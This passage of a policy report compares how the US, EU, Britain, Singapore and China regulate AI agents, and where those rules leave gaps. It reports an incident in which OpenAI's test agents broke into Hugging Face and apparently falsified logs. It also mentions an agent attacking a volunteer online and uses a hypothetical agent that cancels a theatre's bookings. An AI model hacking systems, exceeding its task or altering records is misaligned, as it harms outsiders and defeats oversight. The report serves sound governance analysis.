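The six companies that signed the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, though both sell AI agents. The accord also doesn't cover companies such as HubSpot, whose customers build agents on other companies' models.

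The deadlines are useful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also set their own minimum standards, which may vary a lot. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions. A good auditor would ask whether the software itself blocks forbidden actions.

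Consumer protection law could indirectly give the accord some legal force. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models and that is untrue, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive, much as California is doing with OpenAI's promises. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its promises or by making them vaguer.

The federal government already has one much stronger power in export-control law. The Commerce Department used it to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because they were so capable at hacking, according to a statement in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Export controls can limit who gets a dangerous model, but they are poorly suited to making an ordinary agent safer.

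### Federal standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards that are voluntary for most organisations. In early 2026 it asked for public comments on securing agents and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may access.

If the bookkeeping firm's agent logs in with an employee's password, it can do anything the employee can, and its deletions look to the cloud storage company like the employee's. If the agent has its own identity, the storage company can recognise it, limit it to certain folders and withdraw its access without locking out the employee. The logs will also show whether the employee or the agent deleted the contractor's records.

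Nair (2026), in *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap*, expects no final guidance on agents from NIST's AI risk framework until 2027 or later. The article comes from a site that appears to use AI writers, so the date may be unreliable. According to Baker McKenzie, the federal cyber-security agency (CISA) and its partner agencies have issued guidance that recommends human oversight, logs and giving an agent only the access it needs. Nair therefore goes too far in concluding that the federal government has produced nothing on agents.

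Courts can use voluntary guidance to judge whether a firm was careless. If most bookkeeping firms followed the advice on access, a court might find it careless for one firm to give its agent every client's files. Large customers could also require their suppliers to follow the guidance by contract.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of both parties have proposed rules for agents. Of the three main bills, the AI Kill Switch Act addresses dangerous models, the Stop Rogue AI Act addresses agents inside an organisation, and the AI AGENT Act addresses agents that act for consumers.

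Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would require those companies to be able to cut off users and shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow, restrict or stop a model that might cause catastrophic harm. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company earning $500 million a year from its models would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days.

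That power would probably have come too late for Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. An official couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that neither of them knew about. The bill's duty to preserve records might have helped more, because OpenAI's staff erased the agents' messages when they repaired the system after the July outage.

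A shutdown order would also do little to stop copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't shut those copies down.

The Stop Rogue AI Act covers organisations that use agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 3 September. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that NIST would have a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. An organisation would keep an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory of its agents, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Such logs would have been harder for OpenAI's agents to falsify.

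The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bookkeeping firm could ignore them unless it wanted government work. Several companies support the bill, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Some of them might sell products that help customers comply, which makes their support less informative but isn't a reason to reject the bill.

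Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would protect the people an agent acts for. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the bill calls for a federal registry of trusted agents and would require agents to behave like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. That duty would address the hidden commissions that worry Christina Lee. Sabin adds that the FTC would create independent bodies to vet agent vendors and their security.

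The draft would also limit an agent to what its user has authorised, let the user withdraw that permission and require records. For example, the travel firm's customer could authorise one flight and then cancel the agent's access. That could stop the agent from buying a second ticket, but it wouldn't have prevented the Costa Rican booking, which fell within the customer's instructions.

Warner published the proposal in June as a discussion draft, a version that invites comments before the formal bill. Sabin wrote in September that Warner had introduced it, although the article she linked to calls it a draft.

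Roll Call reports that another bill, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as a loss of control. Other proposals would change who pays when AI causes harm.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Sabin noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress, so companies have more reason to plan for SB 53 and the RAISE Act than for the federal bills.

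### Who gets to regulate, Washington or the states?

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid 50 conflicting sets of state rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override it with a federal law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York finished amending its RAISE Act three months later. The amendments aligned the act with SB 53, which weakened the complaint that state rules conflict, at least for frontier developers.

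The Great American AI Act, introduced in June 2026, would move the governance of frontier models from the states to the federal government. Nair finds that it does not address the particular problems of agents. This omission could matter a lot if the bill displaces state law broadly. A narrow version would replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave states free to set rules for shopping agents. A broad version that blocked all state regulation of AI might prevent a state from requiring approval before an agent pays, even though no federal rule would require it either.

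Companies have a reasonable case for one national standard, because a start-up with customers in every state would struggle if each state required a different approval screen. That case is much stronger if Congress passes a standard than if it only blocks the states from setting their own.

### The case for relying on lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Trump and many Republicans say that heavy regulation could help China overtake the United States.

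Liability has advantages as a way to regulate agents. It applies to start-ups as well as to OpenAI, and it doesn't require Congress to guess which tools agents will use next year. Ohm told senators that the common law, the body of rules that judges develop through cases, is flexible enough to deal with new technology. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, partly because criminal laws written for people often require proof of intent.

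Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argues that negligence law can leave nobody responsible, made a similar objection to the administration's position. He said an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His argument is more convincing for criminal law than for a negligence claim over Hugging Face, because OpenAI had early warnings.

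Critics also doubt the voluntary commitments. At the September hearing Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, warned against "empty declarations". Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, recommended that the law require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies during development. He also wanted companies to preserve the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Investigators could then examine that text as well as the agent's actions, although it doesn't always reliably show why a model did something.

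The administration's two aims may also conflict. Most American liability law, including negligence and nuisance, is state law. If Congress displaced too much state law to protect AI companies from conflicting rules, it could block many of the lawsuits that are supposed to keep those companies careful. A federal law could avoid this by expressly preserving such claims.

Lawsuits are also a poor way to find out about incidents, because victims often can't tell that an agent was involved and the risk of being sued discourages companies from telling them. The Super Intelligence Force's October warning addressed this problem. A law requiring companies to notify the people their agents have harmed would give those people a chance to use the liability rules that Bessent and Sacks favour.

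## How have Britain, Singapore and China responded?

Britain, Singapore and China regulate AI agents without one overarching law like the EU's AI Act. British regulators apply existing laws. Singapore has written a voluntary guide for organisations that use agents. China requires many companies to clear an AI service with officials before offering it to the public.

Suppose a company sells a shopping agent in all three countries. The company wrote the scaffold, rents the model and runs the service, so it is both the agent developer and the deployer. A customer asks for the cheapest washing machine that fits a 60-centimetre gap. The agent compares shops, places an order and pays with the customer's stored card. Some of the shops pay the company a commission.

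### Britain treats the agent like an employee

In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, its advice for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Under this advice, a business is responsible for an agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The shopping company therefore can't excuse a wrong price by blaming its model provider, though it may have a claim against the provider under their contract.

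The comparison with employees applies only to consumer law. It doesn't settle whether a court would hold the company vicariously liable if its agent damaged a shop's website.

One of the CMA's examples closely resembles the washing machine example. A business that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals should make sure the results match what the customer asked for. It should also disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The duty to disclose those links deals with the hidden commissions that worry Christina Lee, without requiring the CMA to decide whether a developer owes shoppers a duty of loyalty.

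The CMA tells businesses to train their agents to comply with the law. It uses "train" broadly, to include choosing data, writing prompts and testing the agent before launch, so a company that rents its model can do it too. If the agent keeps recommending machines that are too wide, the company should quickly refine its prompts or workflows, which it can do without changing the model.

The CMA also wants a person to actively check that the agent is making correct decisions. In its examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's work but doesn't have to approve every transaction. This is probably the better safeguard, because people readily click through approval prompts. A reviewer who compares 50 orders with the customers' requests has a fair chance of noticing that the agent ignores measurements.

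A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. If the shopping company had a worldwide turnover of £40 million, the maximum fine would be £4 million, even if British customers brought in only £2 million. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to impose fines and order redress without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. America's FTC, by contrast, usually can't fine a first offender.

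The guidance isn't legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The company could test its agent differently, but it would still break the law if the agent misled customers about prices.

### Four regulators for one purchase

The customer might also ask the agent to arrange a loan for the washing machine, or let it search old emails for the kitchen's measurements. The loan could bring in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the emails would bring in the data protection regulator, the ICO.

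The CMA and the communications regulator, Ofcom, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, summarises its message in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026): the law still applies to AI agents, and especially to companies that offer them to consumers. The shopping company would therefore be responsible for what its agent did, even if nobody had supervised the purchase.

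The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Technology companies could fall under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also gave examples of good and poor practice and wants agents to have clear limits.

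The requirement for FCA authorisation could be the most important British rule for the shopping company. An agent that only finds a washing machine needs no permission to operate. Connecting one new tool could let it arrange the loan as well, and the company may then need authorisation. Carrying on regulated business without authorisation is a crime in Britain.

Relying on existing regulators means that one incident can fall under several of them. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service, which could involve all four regulators. They might have different expectations or disagree about who should act first. Ashurst also warns that it may be unclear whether the model provider, system provider or deployer is responsible. The CMA's rule avoids much of this problem for customers, because they can hold the business they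 dealt with responsible, but it helps less with working out which supplier caused the fault.

Public services have received less attention. Loosemore notes that the regulators concentrate on consumers, and he knows of no senior government figure who has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could harm its user more than one that buys the wrong washing machine.

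### Britain's plans for serious incidents

Consumer law wouldn't have done much about the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim wasn't OpenAI's customer. The British government has begun to plan for such incidents. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that officials were working out how to respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). They would need to find out what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

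The government is also using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to share the lessons of AI incidents. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand AI cyber-security incidents and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry will come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

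Reports of near misses might have drawn attention to the early signs at OpenAI, but a bill about essential services may not cover a company that tests models or sells a shopping agent.

For now, agent developers have advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. In August it urged organisations to isolate their agents, oversee them and tightly control what they can access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

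Britain also requires little of model providers. Narayan said the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said the government had been working with AI companies and the United States to keep its pre-release access to models. That suggests access depends on cooperation, which a company could withdraw.

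### Singapore's guide for agents

Singapore launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, groups the framework's advice into four parts.

Before using an agent, an organisation should limit the risk by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data. The shopping company could cap each payment and give the agent no access to the customer's email.

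**Human accountability.** The organisation should decide which steps are significant enough to need a person's approval. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent when many are in use. The MDDI announcement also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. The shopping agent might therefore search freely but stop for approval before it pays, showing the machine's width next to the price.

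**Technical controls** include testing the agent before launch and restricting it to a list of approved services. If the list contains only established retailers, the agent can't spend the customer's money at a fake shop advertising a very cheap washing machine.

**User responsibility.** Most of the work here falls on the organisation rather than the user. It should tell customers that they are using an agent, explain the agent's limits and give them a person to contact, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Employees who use agents in their work need training instead.

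IMDA revised the framework on 20 May, four months after its launch. The new version covers systems with several agents, agents bought from other companies and automation bias, and adds case studies from organisations that have applied the advice (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). IMDA is also preparing guidelines for testing agents.

Companies don't have to follow any of this, and following it doesn't protect them from other laws. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies to the shopping agent's customer records. Its Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act lets customers sue over misleading claims. Contract law determines whether an agent's purchase is binding.

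Singapore's highest court has already ruled on a dispute over trades made by software. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because B2C2's program followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer had known, and found that he hadn't been aware of any mistake by the other side.

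That reasoning is hard to apply to the shopping agent. Suppose a shop lists a $600 washing machine for $6 by mistake, and the agent buys it. If a person had noticed the error and bought it anyway, the shop might be able to cancel the sale. But nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to buy at that price, and neither the company nor the customer saw the listing. The ruling leaves open whose knowledge would count.

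### China regulates the service

China's binding rules depend largely on the kind of service a company offers. The most important for agents are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through a programming interface. The shopping company would be a provider even though it rents its model, and the company it rents from would probably be one too.

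Providers must make an agreement with their users, protect what users type and handle complaints. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A company that rents its model would need the model provider's help to correct it.

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. It's unclear whether an agent that only buys household goods meets that test, but officials have applied the test broadly to chatbots open to the public. An application that runs on a model already on file can usually register with the local internet regulator instead. The shopping company would probably have to use a different model in China, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs there.

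The tests behind a filing mostly check what a system says. In a 2024 technical document, China's cyber-security standards committee told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and to get acceptable answers to 90% of them. Most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. An agent could therefore pass the tests and still make mistakes when it acts, such as buying a washing machine that doesn't fit.

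Older laws deal better with the purchase itself. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system, so the agent's order would usually bind the customer, although the shopping company also "uses" the system in a sense. The Personal Information Protection Law bars companies from using automated decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. It also requires separate consent for sensitive data, including financial accounts.

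The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the direction of China's internet regulator, is guidance and creates no penalties. Its principles include preventing a loss of control over AI, and it proposes grading risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale. These criteria are more relevant to agents than a test of written answers. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but only in general terms, without specifying what agent developers should do.

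The 2023 measures don't apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore don't cover a Chinese bakery that uses an agent for its own invoices, or someone who runs OpenClaw at home. If that person let strangers use the agent, the measures could apply, because an individual can be a provider. To reach home users, China's national cyber-emergency centre issued a public warning in March 2026 about OpenClaw's security risks.

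### One shopping agent in three countries

The company's main duties would look roughly like this. The table marks Singapore's voluntary recommendations as advice.

| | Britain | Singapore | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | No approval for ordinary shopping; FCA authorisation may be necessary for loans | No approval; advice to test the agent and limit its access | Possible security assessment and filing, or local registration |
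| What customers must know | Ranking, market coverage and links with suppliers; that they are dealing with AI, if this could affect their decisions | Nothing misleading; advice to explain the agent's limits | Labels on AI-generated content; the service's purpose and intended users |
| Human checks | Regular review by an experienced person, under CMA guidance | Advice to require approval at significant steps | No general rule that a person must approve each purchase |
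| If the agent buys the wrong machine | Customer can usually cancel an online order within 14 days | No general right to cancel an online order | Customer can usually return an online order within seven days |
| Largest fine likely to matter | 10% of worldwide turnover, for breaking consumer law | 10% of turnover in Singapore for larger companies, for misusing personal data | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, for misusing personal data |

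Cancellation rights may help the customer more than any rule about AI. A British customer can return the washing machine without proving that the agent, the model or the company was at fault. Cancellation is much less useful for a concert ticket or a bank transfer.

### Speed, certainty and evidence of compliance

Britain and Singapore have issued guidance quickly, which suits a technology whose tools change every few weeks. Singapore published and revised its framework within four months, and British regulators issued their main documents on agents between March and November 2026 without waiting for a new law. The EU, by contrast, has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

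Singapore's framework is the most practical for an agent developer because it deals with permissions, approval steps and access to tools, but a careless company can ignore it. The CMA's guidance is less detailed about engineering, but the threat of a large fine gives such a company a stronger reason to fix its agent. China gives officials the most control before launch, since they can keep a service off the market. A company has some certainty once its service is on file, but the process tests the wrong thing for an agent that spends money.

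There is little evidence on whether companies comply. The best British evidence comes from the four regulators' letter to ministers of 16 November, which sets out their work and what they expect of companies launching personal agents (DRCF (2026)). Loosemore quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open", although some companies had been constructive. When companies talk to regulators late, agents may reach customers before anyone has checked how the law applies to them, though the delay itself doesn't break the law.

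Singapore's evidence comes mainly from the case studies in its updated framework. These can show other companies how to set an approval step or restrict a tool, but companies volunteer them, so the worst failures are probably missing.

China publishes lists of who has gone through the process. By the end of 2024 its internet regulator had counted 302 generative AI services on file and 105 registered applications, and both numbers have grown since. The lists don't separate agents from chatbots or record what an agent did after launch. A regulator in any of the three countries could learn more by giving the shopping agent 100 test orders and counting how many of the washing machines fit.

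## Which agent makers and which harms do these rules miss?

Suppose someone asks an AI agent for two seats at a sold-out play. The agent finds a flaw in the small theatre's booking system and cancels a whole evening's bookings to free up seats. Refunds and staff time cost the theatre $9,000. Who built the agent largely determines what the law required of the builder beforehand and whether the theatre can get its money back.

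The table compares five builders, with the theatre in the place named at the top of each column. "Duties" are binding rules on AI that apply before any harm, such as testing, filing or disclosure. "Liability" means the theatre could realistically sue somebody or a regulator could fine them, though the case might still fail. General consumer law counts as liability, and voluntary guidance counts as neither.

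| Builder | EU | United States | Britain | Singapore | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model company selling its own agent | Duties and liability | Duties and liability | Liability | Liability | Duties and liability, if it offers the agent there |
| Browser-agent start-up on a rented model | Liability; the main duty is to disclose that people are dealing with AI | Liability | Liability | Liability | Duties and liability |
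| Firm assembling agents on an enterprise platform | Mostly liability; more duties from December 2027 for high-risk uses | Liability; duties for a few uses, such as hiring in some places | Liability | Liability | Liability; duties if it offers the agent to the public |
| Individual running an open-source agent | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually neither; duties if the public can use the agent |
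| Foreign provider of an open-weight model | Some duties on paper; liability hard to enforce | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually neither |

The frontier model company has the most duties and the individual has almost none, though either could have built the agent that emptied the theatre. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties. In most places, the agent's owner could still be liable for carelessness, but the theatre would first have to find the owner.

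A company outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model in the EU normally has to document it and appoint a representative there. Free, open-source models are exempt from most of these duties unless they carry systemic risk. China's rules apply mainly to whoever uses the model to provide a service to the public in China.

Some American rules depend on how a business uses AI, so they do reach small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists New York City's bias audits for hiring tools and a Colorado law that will require disclosure when AI helps make important decisions about people, but neither would help the theatre. The Colorado law starts in January 2027 and replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect.

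### Small builders with powerful agents

The EU's threshold is based on compute, and the thresholds in California and New York are based on compute and revenue, so they leave out a start-up that rents its model, however much its agent can do.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none of them counts inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. More inference can make the same model much more dangerous. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into the theatre's system in one attempt. If it makes 50 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

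1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because an agent may repeat the same mistake. But the start-up has the same duties whether its agent tries once or 50 times.

Developers can also get a capable model without much training of their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, as a way to stay below the thresholds. It also reports that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. The EU's indicative threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider is a third of that computing, so someone who trains a model to stop refusing hacking requests would usually remain far below it.

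Gardhouse and colleagues see California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as an alternative to trying to classify each product's risk, because both laws focus on the developer. But they warn that this approach can miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. The alternative is also only partial, since both laws still have a compute threshold.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that thresholds set what developers must do as their models improve, but do little to determine who may obtain the capability. A company with a systemic-risk model can rent it to a start-up with three employees. The provider's safeguards may come with the model, but the start-up still chooses the agent's tools and permissions.

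*Beyond Training* still describes the thresholds as useful for a first screening of models, but it would be a mistake to assume that everyone below them is low-risk.

### Harm during testing and internal use

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. This makes sense for most research, since a company shouldn't need a compliance file for every failed experiment. But testing an agent can hurt outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

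The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI could argue that it never ran such a trial because it meant to keep its agents isolated. A regulator could answer that the agents were on the real internet for days. The definition seems to describe planned trials, so OpenAI probably has the better argument. That would be odd, because a company whose isolation failed would have fewer duties than one that openly tested its agent on the internet.

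The exclusion covers only activity before release or first use, so a company has less protection when it tests a model that is already on the market.

Companies also use agents for their own work, sometimes long before selling them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo argues that the Act can cover internal use, since a provider can put a system into service for itself. The model inside the system would then be covered too.

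On this reading, the Act would apply to an agent that helps OpenAI's staff in an EU office write code. It might not apply to the same agent helping staff in San Francisco, unless someone in the EU used its output.

Article 2(6) has a separate exemption for systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly. A model built to study how models work internally could qualify, but one that helps the company run its chips more efficiently wouldn't. This line is hard to draw at an AI company because its research may later shape its products.

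Pistillo acknowledges that it is still unclear whether the Act applies to internal use. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters had internal use in mind. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

California's SB 53 clearly covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risk at large frontier developers, and the theatre's $9,000 loss is far too small to count. China's 2023 measures don't cover internal use. In all these places a victim may still be able to sue for negligence, so the rules mainly lack a duty to isolate the agent before anything goes wrong.

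### Many hands

Suppose the browser-agent start-up built the agent that attacked the theatre. The start-up's model provider knew from testing that the model sometimes looks for security flaws when a website blocks it. The start-up knew that its agent could run commands. The supplier of a ticket-search tool knew that its results sometimes included links meant for theatre staff. Anyone who knew all three facts could have predicted the break-in, but no one knew all three.

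Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", which the scholar Helen Nissenbaum described in computing in 1996. The AI Act assigns duties along the value chain and assumes that each company will get the information it needs from the one before. But a company may also need technical access to monitor or override the agent.

The tool supplier is the hardest to place under the Act, which treats it as neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act requires supplier contracts for high-risk systems, and the AI Office may write voluntary template terms for them. But a ticket agent isn't high-risk, so the start-up couldn't rely on the Act to demand a contract.

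Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already report under the Act, perhaps in the AI Office. The pooled information might reveal the model's tendency to look for security flaws, if its provider has to report on systemic risk. It wouldn't reveal the agent's permissions or the faulty links, because neither the start-up nor the tool supplier has to report them.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that laws, in describing agents, focus on a system's apparent reasoning and miss the engineering decisions that determine its risk, such as which tools it can use, what data it can reach and how its loop works. This is too sweeping, because Singapore's framework is largely about those decisions and the EU's Code of Practice requires tests with tools. But Singapore's framework is voluntary and the Code's tests are for providers of the most advanced models, so the criticism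 is fair for a start-up that rents such a model.

### Six regimes, scored layer by layer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, tried to score how much of an agent's work the rules cover. It compared rules in the EU, India, China and the United States with two voluntary standards: NIST's framework for managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

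The book applies each regime to an invented medical system that reads chest X-rays and, in some Indian clinics, can order a follow-up test without a doctor. It divides the system into eight layers. Source data, retrieval of records, the model and its output are familiar from older AI. The other four layers are memory, the agent, its actions and the feedback from them, which matter more once a system acts by itself. The agent layer plans the work and holds authority that a person or another agent has delegated to it.

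Each regime gets a score for each layer:

- 0 if no provision reaches it
- 1 if only indirect rules or voluntary guidance do
- 2 if a general duty does
- 3 if a specific, enforceable duty does

The four familiar layers averaged 1.9 and the other four averaged 1.0. At the agent layer, four of the six regimes scored 0 and the other two, both voluntary standards, scored 1, an average of 0.3. The book found no law that defines how one agent may pass authority to another, and none that requires authorisation for each action. The medical system could comply with every rule and still book a test for a patient whose notes show they declined one.

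The four scores of zero are too harsh. NIST's framework got a 1 just for mentioning agents, so by the same standard the EU, China and the United States should get at least a 1.

| Regime | Score in the book | Corrected score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 0 | 1 | The Code of Practice requires tests of models with tools and scaffolds |
| India | 0 | 0 | The book identifies no provision on agents |
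| China | 0 | 1 | Government guidelines of May 2026 deal specifically with agents |
| United States | 0 | 1 | Contract law recognises agreements that electronic agents make |
| NIST framework | 1 | 1 | It mentions agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 | 1 | It lists autonomy as a risk factor |

The clearest mistake is the zero for China. The book says that China had named agents as a risk but had not yet produced an instrument for them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported on 8 May that three government bodies had jointly issued one.

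China's guidelines for AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, call for separating three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. They also propose filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that a national standard for connecting agents followed in June and gives them digital identities.

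But a score of 2 or 3 would be too high. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as high-level opinions, and much of their text consists of requests for officials to study or explore an idea. A company that ignored the advice on user authorisation wouldn't necessarily break any law.

With these corrections, the average at the agent layer rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and only India still scores zero. But no regime scores above 1, so the book's main finding still holds. None of the six regimes has a binding duty aimed at how an agent plans, delegates or receives authority.

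The averages deserve less weight than the individual scores. Averaging counts the step from nothing to voluntary guidance as equal to the step from a general duty to a specific one, and all the scores are the book's own. The scores also leave out Britain and Singapore. Singapore's framework for agents would earn a 1. Britain is harder to score, because its consumer law imposes a general duty that covers what a shopping agent does to its customers but not what a ticket agent does to a theatre.

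The comparison also gives little weight to ordinary liability law. If a general duty is enough for a score of 2, many countries might earn a 2 for their duty to take reasonable care, at least for an agent's actions. The low scores are therefore better evidence that countries lack rules specific to agents than that they lack any applicable law, although negligence law can fail when several agents cause harm together.

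### Owners the theatre can't find or collect from

The theatre's logs may show only that somebody connected from a home internet account and cancelled the bookings, so the theatre might not even know that an agent was involved. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an unknown person's agent attacked in a blog post, could at least read what the agent had written about him.

If the owner lives abroad, the theatre may need a foreign court to enforce any judgment, which could easily cost more than $9,000. A small company in the theatre's own country may not have the money to pay. In April 2026, the theatre's loss would have equalled about five months' revenue for the average start-up built around OpenClaw.

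The people who wrote the software may have legal protection. China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a report in the Chinese courts' newspaper 人民法院报, explains that liability requires fault unless a law says otherwise. It adds that courts may excuse someone who publishes code for free and discloses its functions and security risks. That provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it may not cover a break-in.

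The EU's new product liability rules also protect many volunteers. Such exemptions are reasonable because these people earn nothing from the agent and can't control who runs it. But if the owner is anonymous too, the theatre has nobody to sue.

### The case for regulating only the model companies

Someone could agree that all these gaps exist and still oppose new rules for agents, because general law already applies to all five builders, however little computing power they used and whether or not their product counts as an agent.

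Rules written for today's agents may also become outdated quickly. A law that required a person to approve every command would have preserved a safeguard that most of Anthropic's paid testers clicked through. But rules on model companies have the same problem, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

The better argument is efficiency. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that fixing some risks once, in the model, is more reliable than asking every agent developer to build overlapping safeguards. Their examples include models reproducing sensitive training data. The same could be true of hacking. Nearly all the prominent agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so if those three model families reliably refused to exploit security flaws, the theatre would be safer from thousands of builders whom no regulator could inspect.

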